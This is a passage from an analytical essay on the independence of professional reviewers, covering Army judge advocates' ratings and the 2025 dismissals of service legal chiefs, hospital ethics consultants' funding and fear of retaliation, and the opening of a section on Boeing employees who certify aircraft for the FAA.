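Cohen thinks the main problem is the performance rating. Two people rate each Army judge advocate who advises on operations. The senior lawyer at their base, the Staff Judge Advocate, rates their performance. Their unit's commander, who also asks for their approval during operations, is usually the "senior rater" and judges their potential by ticking a box such as "Most Qualified" or "Highly Qualified". Promotion boards give that box the most weight, and an officer without good enough marks may have to leave the Army.

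This complicates Dickinson's account of a separate professional hierarchy. The brigade lawyer can still call a senior lawyer for advice, and Army rules require a lawyer facing an unresolved ethical conflict to do so. But Cohen points out that a commander may see the call as an attempt to undermine him, and the commander's half of the lawyer's rating counts for more.

Cohen is persuasive about the incentive but less persuasive about its effects. He gives no figures on how often lawyers changed their advice, or on whether commanders gave lower ratings to those who objected. Much of his case about ratings comes from a 2015 article on Army officers in general, and his account of the operations centre relies heavily on one military lawyer's essay. He also cites correspondence with a retired major and an article by Jones. Cohen had served as an engineer officer and was studying law when he wrote.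 His sources agree that the pressure exists, but they don't make it possible to separate the effect of ratings from the effects of exhaustion, being watched by colleagues and wanting to help the mission succeed.

Some evidence points the other way. Hillman describes judge advocates who limited targets and opposed the torture of detainees after 2001, which sometimes damaged their careers. But the best-known opponents of torture were senior lawyers in Washington who did not work beside a field commander every day, so their courage is weak evidence of how a captain in an operations room would act. A commander who is accountable for unlawful strikes has good reason to value a lawyer who prevents them, and may rate that lawyer highly. David Petraeus, who commanded in Iraq and Afghanistan, said that "You can never have enough lawyers," though generals can be expected to say such things in public.

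An experiment could help show whether lawyers' objections depend on who rates them. The Army could give the same invented strike files to similar lawyers, some with a commander as senior rater and others rated only by lawyers, and compare their objections. If the Army changed the rating system, it could also start with a randomly chosen half of its brigades and compare them with the rest.

Cohen wants the Army to remove commanders from these lawyers' ratings and have senior lawyers fill both rating roles. He would copy the language of a 1968 law that forbids commanders to prepare reports on military judges' performance. The Army's sexual assault prosecutors, defence lawyers and victims' lawyers also have protection from local commanders. Outside the military, about half of corporate compliance officers report to their company's board.

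He also proposes adding career incentives to the Army's definition of a "personal interest" that can disqualify a lawyer from advising. This change seems hard to apply on its own. If a future rating counted as a disqualifying conflict, almost every lawyer with a commander as senior rater would be disqualified, and the Army would have to find replacements, even in the middle of the night. The change would make more sense once commanders no longer rated lawyers, as a rule for the unusual conflicts that remained.

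Most of the objections Cohen considers are about trust. A lawyer whose performance the commander does not rate might respond less quickly, give overly cautious advice, or seem like an outsider. He replies that professionals will still want to do the job well. That may underestimate the problem, because a commander who distrusts the lawyer can consult them later or less often. Dickinson's account suggests that the lawyer needs to be both independent and welcome in the room, and changing who rates the lawyer could plausibly make them more independent but less welcome. One compromise would be to let commanders comment on whether the lawyer was available, prompt and clear, and let senior lawyers judge the lawyer's potential.

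Changing how brigade lawyers are rated would still leave their legal superiors exposed to pressure from commanders. Under Cohen's plan, the Staff Judge Advocate would do more of the rating, but Cohen notes that a senior commander normally gives the Staff Judge Advocate both ratings. Pressure could then reach the brigade lawyer through the Staff Judge Advocate instead of directly from the brigade commander. The events of 2025 showed that the same problem exists at the top of the legal branch.

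### The dismissals of February 2025

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force, Joe Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's Judge Advocate General had already retired early, and an acting successor held the post. Kubasiak counts three dismissals in *After JAG firings, a difficult truth about military legal independence*, but West (2026) distinguishes the two firings from the retirement in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

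These officers advise the leaders of their service on matters such as personnel and litigation, and they oversee the recruitment and training of its lawyers. They do not approve air strikes, so the dismissals could affect targeting cells mainly by changing who leads the profession and by showing junior lawyers that people who object can be dismissed.

Before Berger lost his job, he had doubts about using Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement and asked whether they had the right training, according to unnamed sources in *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits of military action*, Natasha Bertrand's October 2025 report for CNN. The department's acting general counsel, Charlie Young, told him to stop meddling in state affairs. When Berger's office wanted to discuss the legality of firing large numbers of probationary employees, Young refused to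 talk to its staff and said he would speak only to the Army's top civilian lawyer.

A social media account then accused Berger of breaking Hegseth's rules against diversity programmes, which the Army denied, and Hegseth fired him a week later. Hegseth told reporters that he saw the fired lawyers as potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief", which suggests that their role as advisers was relevant to the firings. The timing alone does not prove that Berger was fired for his advice.

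Hegseth's complaint about the lawyers is slightly odd, because they cannot block anything and he could have heard their objections and gone ahead. A legal objection still matters, because officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders and may hesitate if they know that their service's top lawyer has doubts. The objection may also become evidence later. Removing the adviser can prevent both effects, which overruling the advice would not do.

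Hegseth's distrust of military lawyers goes back at least to his time as a platoon leader in Iraq in 2005. By his account, lawyers told his soldiers not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he pointed it at them with intent to fire. Hegseth told his platoon the rule would get people killed. Officials who know his thinking told Bertrand that a later war crimes investigation, which effectively ended his commander's career, hardened his views. Hegseth's lawyer Tim Parlatore, whom he chose to coordinate an overhaul of the military legal system, has complained that judge advocates' recommendations carry too much weight and that nobody outside sees the reasons for them.

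Baker and colleagues reasonably distinguish what the law requires from what a lawyer merely considers prudent. If lawyers present cautious policy as binding law, they take a choice away from the commander, and soldiers may bear the risk. An elected government is also entitled to loosen a policy that its predecessors adopted. If a lawyer does not separate the two, the remedy would be to ask which part of the advice is law and overrule the rest.

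Kubasiak, an Army judge advocate whose own boss was among those dismissed, has some sympathy for the government's position. He writes that military lawyers' opinions determine what the department can do, so their work is always part of making policy, even though they like to think of themselves as neutral. The legal corps largely chooses its own leaders, and when their reading of the law conflicts with an administration's aims, he sees no way to settle the matter except by firing them. But he thinks firing people over perceived disagreement, with no evidence of misconduct or incompetence, will push their successors towards convenient advice.

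Kubasiak suggests choosing new Judge Advocates General after each presidential election and finishing within the first 100 days of the new term. This would give every administration a say at a predictable time and might make sudden dismissals less tempting. It would also tie the top legal posts more closely to elections. Bertrand's sources said that Hegseth's staff asked candidates for the fired officers' posts about COVID-19 vaccination and transgender troops under President Biden, and put less weight on how the candidates interpreted the law. Kubasiak's timetable would not have prevented such questions.

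The rank of the top service lawyers has also changed. They held two stars after the 2001 attacks, when several of them opposed the harsh interrogation of detainees, and their rank often kept them out of the meetings where others decided the matter. Congress raised the posts to three stars in 2008. It dropped the legal requirement in the defence act for 2017, but the officers kept three stars until 2025, when Hegseth filled the posts with two-star officers. A former senior defence official told Bertrand that a two-star sits against the wall at high-level meetings and cannot attend some of them at all. Lower rank can therefore bypass the lawyers without anyone deciding to ignore a particular piece of advice.

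Two junior judge advocates told the journalist Bertrand that they had become more nervous about giving independent legal opinions because they feared dismissal. An Army lawyer said, "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed." This is better evidence of withheld objections than most studies of reviewers provide, since the lawyers were still in the job and described a current fear. But it comes from a handful of people out of thousands, whom Bertrand did not choose at random, and none of them described an unlawful operation that went ahead because they kept quiet. Bertrand also reports that some judge advocates were unconcerned.

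One Navy lawyer described an incentive in the opposite direction: a future administration may review what today's lawyers approved, so it is unwise to stray too far from what one knows to be correct. That may deter flagrantly bad advice on a famous operation, but it probably has much less effect on advice about a routine strike that nobody is likely to review.

### Disputed advice on the boat strikes

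In 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean whose crews the government suspected of smuggling drugs. Several current and former judge advocates told Bertrand that the strikes did not appear lawful. Her sources also said that international lawyers in the Pentagon's Office of General Counsel had raised concerns. According to them, the office's leading expert on international law, Michael D'Annunzio, had been left out of discussions about whether the strikes were legal. D'Annunzio was due to move to a post at NATO.

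The Pentagon rejected this. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that "No lawyer involved has questioned the legality of the Caribbean strikes" and that lawyers had advised in advance that the strikes were permissible. He also said that those involved in operations had the opportunity to disagree. The Pentagon relied on a Justice Department opinion that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which the government had not published when Bertrand wrote.

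In an armed conflict, forces may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Outside one, killing a suspected smuggler is much harder to justify, however carefully the targeting cell identifies the boat and chooses the weapon. If the US government has already decided that a conflict exists, the judge advocate beside the commander can check the target and the precautions but has little practical chance of getting that decision reconsidered.

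The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Parnell spoke only of lawyers with knowledge of the operations. If officials leave the doubters out, every lawyer who remains may sincerely agree, and the department can report that nobody objected. Their agreement therefore means little without knowing how officials chose them. The accounts still conflict over the lawyers in the Office of General Counsel, unless those lawyers also lacked knowledge of the operations. To resolve this, an investigator would need the written advice, its dates, and a list of who received the plans.

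In another case, the lawyers objected and officials did not listen. Before President Trump visited Fort Bragg in June 2025, the White House asked for a parade of all 50,000 troops stationed there. A source told Bertrand that uniformed lawyers strongly advised against it because of the rules on political activity. The base dropped the parade because there was too little time to arrange it, not because of the lawyers' advice. As the lawyers had warned, people sold political merchandise at the event, and some soldiers cheered and jeered at political remarks. Better ratings or more courage would not have helped the lawyers, since they had already objected.

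### Transfers and the 2026 review

Hegseth also moved judge advocates into other work. In August 2025, he authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges for renewable six-month terms. If all 600 came from the roughly 5,000 on active duty, that would be 12% of them, but the Pentagon said it was also considering civilian lawyers. West reports that the Pentagon also lent dozens of judge advocates to federal prosecutors' offices in Minnesota, Tennessee and Washington, D.C., for cases with no military connection.

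Some of the lawyers were badly placed to do this work. In February 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota held one in contempt over the government's repeated failures to obey court orders. The lawyer had never practised in federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month. West argues that both kinds of transfer break laws limiting the military's role in civilian law enforcement and take lawyers away from commanders and courts-martial.

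A former senior defence official told Bertrand that the transfers were part of a plan to get lawyers out of the way of operational forces. The public evidence does not establish such a plan. The Justice Department had asked for help, its offices had vacancies to fill, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon picked lawyers for transfer because of their advice. But when a lawyer who raises objections is transferred, the commander loses that scrutiny whatever the motive, and the remaining lawyers have more work and less time to look into a doubtful target.

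In March 2026, Hegseth announced a review of the military's legal offices. He said judge advocates had been drawn away from "advising commanders in the fight" and that civilian lawyers should take on work unrelated to operations. A later memo assigned federal litigation and coordination with the Justice Department to the civilian general counsels. West replies that Hegseth helped create this problem by transferring military lawyers to civilian courts. West agrees with the stated goal and wants Congress to ban such transfers.

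The reform could bring more lawyers into targeting cells. An official told Bertrand in 2025 that one aim of Parlatore's overhaul was to have fewer uniformed lawyers at the Pentagon and more in operations. Commanders might then get earlier and better-informed advice. But Dickinson thought that lawyers in the field also needed a professional hierarchy behind them. If the Pentagon sends lawyers forward while weakening the senior officers they would call for support, those lawyers will lose much of what helps them disagree with commanders.

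Later in 2026, former judge advocates wrote in Just Security's *Thoughts for Judge Advocates in Challenging Times* that the challenges facing serving lawyers were greater than ever. By then, US forces had also invaded Venezuela and gone to war with Iran.

### What the law protects

Federal law already explicitly protected independent legal advice when these events occurred. Under the Navy's statute, "No officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere" with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give it, and the Army and Air Force have parallel provisions. The Navy's version, as West quotes it, also covers lawyers assigned to military units who advise commanders. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, told the Senate in 2025 that they would respect this independence.

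The law protects a lawyer's ability to give advice, but it does not clearly protect the lawyer's job afterwards or oblige officials to seek the advice. It did not prevent Hegseth from dismissing two Judge Advocates General, lowering the rank of their posts or sending their subordinates elsewhere, and it did not get Berger's staff a conversation with Young. One could reasonably argue that firing someone for their legal opinions is itself interference, but a fired general would need somebody willing to enforce that reading, and it would not help if the secretary gave another reason or none.

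Congress responded in the defence act for 2026. The Defense Secretary must now notify Congress of any removal of a Judge Advocate General, and give a reason, within five days after it takes effect. This makes an unexplained dismissal harder and creates a record that legislators can question. But the notice is due only after the officer has gone, and "loss of confidence" might satisfy the rule. The rule also doesn't cover junior military lawyers, such as a captain in an operations centre.

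West wants Congress to go further and allow a Judge Advocate General to be removed only for good cause. European data protection law already gives some civilian reviewers comparable protection by forbidding employers to dismiss them for doing their job. West would also restore the position's three-star rank and give each Judge Advocate General sole authority over personnel decisions for the service's lawyers. That would stop commanders and political appointees from directly reassigning lawyers they found troublesome, but it would also make the choice of Judge Advocate General much more important. One who deferred to them could do more damage with sole authority than with shared authority, and the good-cause rule would make that person hard to replace.

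West also proposes a career path for specialists in operational law, which bears more directly on targeting. The services have built one for military justice but not for operational law. The new path would give commanders more experienced advisers, and might make a lawyer's prospects depend more on a reputation among other lawyers than on one commander's opinion. That shift would be small if commanders still filled in the decisive box on the rating form, so the proposal would work best alongside Cohen's reform.

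Almost all these proposals concern what happens to lawyers who speak up. Preventing a command from bypassing its own lawyer would need a different rule. For example, the rule could require that lawyer to see every planned strike and the legal opinion behind it, and to record a view before the commander decides. For urgent strikes, the lawyer could record that view immediately afterwards. An inspector from outside the command could then compare the strikes with the opinions and find any that no lawyer had seen.

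## Hospital ethics consultants

A hospital ethics consultant helps staff, patients and families who disagree about treatment or do not know what is right. Many are physicians, nurses, social workers or chaplains who do this alongside another job. Others, often called clinical ethicists, trained mainly in philosophy or bioethics. The New Jersey Supreme Court endorsed hospital ethics committees in 1976 in the case of Karen Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose father wanted doctors to turn off her ventilator. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* recounts that in 1983 a US presidential commission expected the committees to offer only non-binding advice.

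Consultants therefore have about as much formal power as judge advocates, who advise commanders but cannot stop a strike. But consultants are easier to leave out, because a lawyer normally reviews a planned strike, while a hospital usually holds an ethics consultation only if somebody asks for one. Physicians may stop requesting consultations from a consultant who annoys them.

### A dispute over life support

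At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, intensive care nurses often call an ethics consultant because they feel a patient's treatment is doing no good. Relias Media's *Study Sheds Light on Why Nurses Want Ethics Consults* describes an elderly man who was on a ventilator with several organs failing. His family insisted that staff try to revive him if his heart stopped, and the nurses found this very distressing.

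Orr and Shelton (2009), in *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, describe a method they developed over 20 years, and it would suit a dispute like this one. The consultant first talks to whoever made the request and tries to identify the ethical question. "Can you help us figure out what to do?" is too vague. In the Chicago case, a better question might be whether the family can insist on resuscitation that the physicians expect to fail.

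The consultant then finds out whether the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, knows about the request. Orr and Shelton write that most hospitals let a consultation go ahead over the attending's objection, but some give the attending a veto and others have no written rule. Orr and Shelton think anyone involved in the patient's care should be able to request one. They will sometimes keep the caller's name from the attending, but they refuse to hold a formal consultation in secret. If a nurse doesn't want the physician to know, they offer only to meet her and help her cope.

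Next, the consultant reads the patient's chart and interviews people. The bedside nurse knows how alert he has been, and the physicians know his chances. A social worker or chaplain may have heard something from the family that nobody else has. His family doctor might remember a conversation about ventilators from years ago. Orr and Shelton say hospital staff often overlook the family doctor as a source. The consultant also sees the patient and asks the family what kind of person he was before he became ill. Everyone then often meets together.

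Orr and Shelton try to put a report in the patient's chart on the day of the request. It includes the question, the people consulted, the patient's story, the ethical analysis and usually one to four recommendations. Because the advice is not binding, they write that stopping the ventilator would be ethically permissible, rather than giving a command such as "stop the ventilator". They can also mark an option as impermissible.

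One sample report, based on a real patient, concerns a 68-year-old woman on dialysis with a spreading infection in one leg and poor circulation in the other. She kept refusing dialysis but would not agree to a do-not-resuscitate order. The consultant talked with her, her family and her physician, and they all agreed she could make her own decisions. The report recommended respecting her refusals, keeping her comfortable and avoiding procedures that would only burden her. The attending physician had requested the consultation, so the consultant had little reason to expect hostility.

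In the harder cases, the attending did not want the consultation and can disregard the report. The consultant may also feel pressure earlier, during the meeting. Orr and Shelton say that when they are heavily involved in a case, their recommendations tend to rest on a consensus they helped build. If the attending has the most power in the meeting, a consensus may just be the attending's view. Tarzian and Wocial (2015) warn in *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* that agreement among the participants does not by itself show that an outcome is defensible.

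### Who employs and pays consultants

Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed 462 general hospitals from a random sample of 600. About 97% had some kind of ethics programme, which might cover staff education and hospital policy as well as consultations. An average of 11 people worked on each programme, but eight of them spent less than an hour a week on it. Only 5.9% of hospitals had anyone who did this work full time.

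| | Under 100 beds | 500 beds or more | All hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who did ethics work in the past year | 6.6 | 20.8 | 11.0 |
| Their combined hours per week | 5.6 | 104.0 | 29.1 |
| People with pay specifically for ethics work | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Hospitals naming lack of resources as the greatest challenge | 42.9% | 63.3% | 48.5% |
| Hospitals naming underuse as the greatest challenge | 50.0% | 16.5% | 34.0% |

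Danis and colleagues found that in 71% of hospitals, nobody received pay specifically for ethics work, though they excluded answers they found implausible and advise caution about all their pay data. Many of these consultants probably did ethics work during paid hours in another job. A nurse, for example, can attend an ethics meeting during a paid shift, but her pay and promotion depend on the nursing department. An older national survey, cited by Tarzian and Wocial, estimated that 29,000 people spent 314,000 hours on consultations in a year, or about 11 hours each. For most of them, any career pressure would come through their other job, where they may need help from a colleague whose plan they questioned.

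Where ethics work was funded, the hospital itself paid in 73% of cases, its parent hospital system in 23%, and a university in under 1%. The senior leader responsible for ethics was the chief executive in 28% of hospitals, the chief medical officer in 24%, the chief nursing officer in 19%, the chief operating officer in 5%, and someone else in the rest.

Hospital leaders seem supportive by some measures. About four in five programmes had a representative among the hospital's executives. Danis and colleagues also asked one well-informed person per hospital to name its greatest challenge, and only 3.8% named lack of leadership support. But each person could name only one challenge, so someone who named money could also have had unsupportive leaders, and leaders decide the budget. One respondent complained of a "lack of interest in ethics unless it is to back up a doctor".

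### Authority that depends on being invited

Clinical ethicists often tell staff that they are not the "ethics police". Will Schupmann, then a doctoral student in sociology at UCLA, used the phrase in the title of a 2023 study based on 2021 interviews with 31 clinical ethicists across the United States. Clinical ethicists hope to help staff and also to act as a watchdog over medical decisions, but Schupmann found that they struggled to get the expertise, formal authority and trust they needed to be a watchdog.

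The ethicists' influence varied widely, according to Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?*, which summarises the interviews. Some ethicists received hundreds of requests a year, and hospital lawyers brought them into cases. Others received very few requests. At some hospitals, physicians tended to follow risk managers, who try to protect the hospital from lawsuits, rather than the ethicist.

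Ethicists without medical training had a harder time. One such ethicist usually asked a colleague who was also a clinician to give the recommendations to doctors. *The VALUE Study* (2026) reports the same attitude in interviews at the Gemelli hospital in Rome. Five interviewees said explicitly what profession the consultant should have, and three of them wanted only physicians to do the job.

Some of Schupmann's examples are clear cases of bypassing. In one, a department chair told clinicians never to call the ethics service, and in another, an attending physician discouraged nurses who had wanted to call earlier. Other clinicians stay away because they doubt that a consultation will help. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres about end-of-life decisions. Some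 regarded ethics committees as unhelpful and avoided them. Giving consultants more protection would do little to change this, because they would have to become more useful to win these clinicians over.

One ethicist told Schupmann that they had considered taking concerns to the chief medical officer but worried that the attending physician might not request an ethics consultation in future. This is direct evidence of an unselfish reason to withhold an objection. If that physician would have called about ten more patients, keeping quiet about one might do more good overall. But an ethicist could reason this way in every case, including the worst ones, and can never check how many calls an objection would have prevented.

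Another ethicist began consultations by reassuring the team that physicians still make the final decision about treatment. This is true and probably makes people less defensive, but it also reminds them that they can ignore the advice. The book chapter *We are the Ethics Police* objects to this deference and argues, with qualifications, that ethicists should give moral recommendations and act as watchdogs, because silencing them in the name of respect for different values leads to seriously unethical care. Schupmann's interviews suggest why many ethicists are reluctant to do this. An ethicist often depends on the person under review to ask for the next review.

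### The emotional strain of the work

In The Hastings Center's *Turning Lemons into Lemonade*, Anna Goff, who did ethics consultations as a graduate student, recalls a case involving a critically ill patient close to her own age. She had been paying attention to everyone's feelings except her own, and she cried over a case for the first time when an off-duty mentor phoned to ask how she was coping.

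Goff, Michie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 US clinical ethicists between May and September 2023 for *The Emotional Impact of Clinical Ethics Work on Clinical Ethicists*, and found that the work affected them profoundly. The ethicists described grief, anger and helplessness, but also satisfaction when they had helped to resolve a case. Many felt isolated. Colleagues were a major source of support, and some ethicists who had none at their own hospital relied on people elsewhere.

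Ethicists' uncertainty about their role made the strain worse. Goff told the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that ethicists might end up in situations they were not properly trained for. The uncertainty could also weaken their judgement, because an ethicist who is unsure whether to mediate or evaluate may count a calm meeting as a success even if it ends in a bad decision.

Participants valued protected time off service, when nobody could call them to a case. Some hospitals limited ethicists to two consecutive weeks on call. Others had several on call at once or gave complex cases to a team. Goff thinks such arrangements could improve the quality of ethics work as well as ethicists' well-being. That seems likely when tired people are making difficult judgements, but the interviews did not test it.

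Many participants spoke of moral distress. *Clinicians’ Perceptions About Institutional Factors in Moral Distress* (2025) explains that the philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term for what clinicians experience when they believe social, hierarchical or institutional constraints prevent them from acting on their values. A common source is life-sustaining treatment that seems to offer no benefit, which clinicians believe 20% to 40% of seriously ill patients receive near the end of life.

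Goff and colleagues suggest that ethicists sometimes have "secondary moral distress" instead, because they absorb clinicians' distress without providing the care themselves. This fits Goff's own story, but it fits less well for the ethicist who held back from going to the chief medical officer, because that ethicist had their own duty to speak up about the case and felt unable to carry it out freely.

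Other recent research has also focused on emotions. *Emotional Responses in Clinical Ethics Consultation Decision-Making* (Dahò, 2025) studied 52 consultants in the United States and Europe. *Exploring Learners’ Experiences with Clinical Ethics Consultations* (Christopoulos, Sobode and colleagues, June 2026) drew on written accounts by seven trainees in Canada. Knowing how consultants feel is useful, but their feelings may not show whether they still notice problems and give blunt advice.

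### Threats to the consultants themselves

There is little direct evidence that hospitals threaten or punish ethics consultants, and most of it is anecdotal. In Relias Media's *Be on Your Best Behavior*, Klugman, now a professor at DePaul University, recalls shadowing a physician as an ethics student. The physician asked to borrow a stethoscope, and Klugman reminded him that ethics students do not carry one. From then on, the physician was curt, mostly ignored him and let doors slam in his face. At the end of the day, the physician angrily asked him, "So, was I ethical?" Another ethicist, Margie Atkinson, recalls an intensive care physician telling her during her first consultation that he didn't know why they consulted ethics. These stories show that peers can be hostile, but neither involves a threat to anyone's job.

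*A Pilot Qualitative Study of “Conflicts of Interests and/or Conflicting Interests”* (Frolic and Chidwick, 2010) addresses the question more directly. Frolic and Chidwick interviewed 13 clinical bioethicists across Canada about conflicts of interest in their work. Participants said these experiences had significantly affected them personally and professionally. The study combines their accounts into five composite cases, a sensible way to protect people in a small profession. Neither the composites nor 13 interviews can show how often such conflicts occur.

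Professional bodies have long worried about this issue. According to Tarzian and Wocial, the Canadian Bioethics Society set up a group in 1999 to examine the working conditions of bioethicists without the job security of tenure. The group's draft code asked bioethicists to advocate for suitable employment conditions. In the United States, the 2011 edition of the profession's main standards listed working conditions among the subjects on which consultants would welcome guidance. This suggests that working conditions cause some consultants trouble, but it is weak evidence that administrators put pressure on them.

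The lack of evidence could mean that hospitals rarely retaliate against ethics consultants. They have less need to than most employers, since they can ignore the advice or not ask for it. Consultants may also avoid provoking anyone. In a national survey, researchers could ask consultants whether an administrator had ever told them to change a recommendation, and what happened if they refused.

### Fear among the people who call

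Better figures exist for the staff who request consultations. *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* describes a survey of 1,215 nurses and social workers in four US states, published in 2008. Of these, 602 said they had access to an ethics consultation service. *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2008) gives the following results for that group:

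| Experience or view of retaliation for seeking a consultation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had experienced it | 17 | 2.8% |
| Had seen colleagues experience it | 55 | 9.1% |
| No experience of it, but thought it a realistic fear | 182 | 30.2% |
| Did not think it was a problem | 305 | 50.8% |

These people call the reviewers rather than serve as reviewers, so the 2.8% does not measure how many ethics consultants have suffered retaliation. It may also understate the risk of calling, because it includes people who had access to a service but had never used it. If only a third of the people with access had ever requested a consultation, the 17 would be about 8% of those who had.

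The researchers found no clear association between fear and either whether staff had requested a consultation or how often they did. They concluded that fear was common but did not reduce requests. The second claim is too confident, because the study could easily have missed a large deterrent effect. Their best estimate was that fear lowered the odds of requesting a consultation by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% lower to 89% higher. If half of unafraid staff had requested a consultation, the best estimate would put the share among fearful staff at 39%, but the interval would allow anything from 18% to 65%.

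Even if the study had been much larger, fear and behaviour might still have seemed unrelated. Someone who requests a consultation and gets a hostile reaction learns to be afraid, while someone who has never asked may have no reason to think about the risk. Experience would then make frequent callers more fearful, which could hide any deterrent effect of fear. The nurses with the most troubling cases may also have both the most reason to call and the most to fear.

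Calling an ethics consultant also has benefits that can outweigh the fear. In a survey of 842 employees at a children's hospital, described in *Nurses and Physicians Find Ethics Consults Helpful, But for Different Reasons* (2022), nurses mainly valued help with communication and relationships, such as getting the team to agree on a plan or giving everyone a say. Such a request need not accuse anybody. A nurse might willingly call about a quarrelling family and still keep quiet about a surgeon who rushes patients through consent forms, so a count of all requests would miss the most important unreported concerns, those about colleagues.

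Some nurses get an ethics consultation without formally requesting it. Orr and Shelton note that a nurse may suggest the consultation while a physician writes the order in the chart. That might protect the nurse, but only if a physician is willing to order it.

Other accounts suggest that fear does stop some people. One of Schupmann's ethicists described a nurse who feared losing her job after reporting concerns about informed consent. In *Many Nurses Hesitate to Ask for Ethics Consult*, Claudia Sotomayor, who runs the consultation service at Georgetown University's bioethics centre, lists worry about retaliation among the usual reasons nurses give for never requesting a consultation. Other nurses wrongly believe that only the attending physician can ask, or don't know the service exists. Austin (2017), in *What Is the Role of Ethics Consultation in the Moral Habitability*, quotes a participant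 in an earlier study who stayed silent because she feared being "cut adrift" by her colleagues. A rule against dismissal would not have prevented them from withdrawing their support.

### Judging one's own employer

A hospital often has a stake in the disputes its consultants review. In the Chicago case, the man's treatment used an intensive care bed that another patient might have needed, and his family might have sued if staff had refused to revive him. If nurses complain that a ward has too few staff to be safe, the consultants are reviewing the hospital's own conduct.

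Relias Media's *Ethicists’ recommendations aren’t always accepted* advises ethicists to tell patients that the consultant is "an impartial third party". A consultant may well have no personal preference about the outcome, but the hospital pays them, and a family who learned this afterwards could reasonably feel misled. Consultants would do better to say at the start who employs them and who receives their report.

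Defenders of employed ethicists can reasonably reply that, on one common view of the job, consultants don't judge anyone. *The nurse practitioner ethicist* (2025) describes their primary goal as helping people reach a resolution, not choosing the treatment. An outsider would also know less about the hospital. Austin writes that an engaged ethicist will come to see an organisation's "moral sore spots", bad practices so common that staff no longer question them. Her examples include delaying conversations with patients about their wishes, and the low standard some physicians accept for informed consent. A visitor who spent one afternoon on the ward would probably miss both. But an ethicist who has worked there for ten years may also have stopped questioning them, which would be a form of capture.

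In January 2014, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main US professional body, adopted its first code of ethics for hospital ethics consultants. *Ethics for Ethicists?* (Yarmolinsky, 2016) points out that professions write codes partly to explain why they deserve trust. The ASBH code directs consultants to manage conflicts of interest and of obligation. Its drafters drew on ASBH standards from 1998, which were more specific. Under those standards, consultants should withdraw from a case if they have a personal or professional bias, or disclose relationships that might bias them. They should also avoid conflicts between themselves and their institution that could undermine the consultation.

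Recusal works well when a consultant's sister is the attending physician, because somebody else can take the case, but it works badly when the conflict comes from the employer, because the replacement usually has the same employer. Cohen's proposal to treat career incentives as a disqualifying interest for military lawyers had a similar problem. Consultants can easily disclose a conflict, but the family must then guess how much to discount their advice. A professional society can tell consultants to be honest, but it cannot stop a hospital from cutting an honest consultant's budget.

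Hospitals could make recusal more useful by agreeing to lend each other consultants. If a complaint concerned a hospital's own staffing, billing or legal interests, a consultant from another hospital would lead the review, and a local colleague could help them find the right people and records. The visitor might still hope for a favour in return, so the two hospitals should not simply swap cases.

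### Which protections would help

Team consultation has the best support in the interviews, since ethicists said that colleagues helped them cope. It should also make disagreeing with an attending physician easier, because a single ally sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. But a team drawn entirely from one department could share that department's assumptions, and many small hospitals could not assemble a trained team at all. Regular calls with ethicists at other hospitals would be an inexpensive substitute.

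Protected time off service should reduce exhaustion, but it doesn't give a consultant more authority over a physician who refuses to listen. For the many part-time consultants, a more basic step would be to set aside paid hours for ethics work and have someone outside their clinical department assess that work, since the department may otherwise see it as lost time.

One respondent to Danis and colleagues asked hospitals not to judge ethics services by patient satisfaction or length of stay. A consultant whose budget depends on shorter stays has a reason to favour stopping treatment, even if nobody mentions the budget during a case.

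Consultants would find it easier to challenge a physician if they reported outside clinical departments. In many hospitals, the senior leader for ethics is the chief medical officer or chief nursing officer, either of whom may have to defend the staff involved. Reporting to the chief executive avoids some of this conflict but helps less when the complaint is about the hospital, because the chief executive is responsible for its finances and reputation. Direct access to the board would work better in those cases. Another survey respondent wanted an annual report to the board. Danis and colleagues did not examine whether consultants spoke more freely under one arrangement than another, so the arguments for each are based on incentives rather than results.

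Consultants can now also earn a certification, the HEC-C. It could give them an outside standard to cite when someone asks them to soften a report, and it may reassure physicians who doubt their competence. But Goff told Kusterbeck that the validity of certification is questionable because ethicists lack a shared professional identity. Tarzian and Wocial also acknowledge that knowledge and skills are much easier to assess than integrity in a particular case. An exam can't test whether a consultant who knows the rules on refusing treatment will repeat them to an angry surgeon.

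These measures do little about physicians who never call an ethics consultant. Letting staff request consultations anonymously would help a little, and Relias Media's *‘Mere Presence’ of Ethicist Can Encourage Nursing Participation* recommends it so that nurses can speak without risking reprisal. On a small ward, though, the physician may easily guess who called.

Automatic review looks more promising. Austin suggests that a hospital could require an ethics review whenever a patient has spent 30 days in intensive care. Nobody would have to request the review, so nobody could be punished for requesting it, and the consultant would not need the attending physician's goodwill to see the next case. The workload seems manageable for a large hospital. In the older national survey, a consultation took just under nine hours of staff time on average. A hospital with 50 such patients a year would need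 about 440 hours, roughly a fifth of one full-time job.

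## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Boeing cannot sell an airliner without a reviewer's approval, and most of these reviewers work for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises them to decide, on its behalf, whether designs and finished aircraft comply with its rules, while Boeing pays them and manages their careers. Unlike military lawyers and hospital ethics consultants, they have something close to stop authority, but using it means delaying their own employer's product.

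### How delegated certification works

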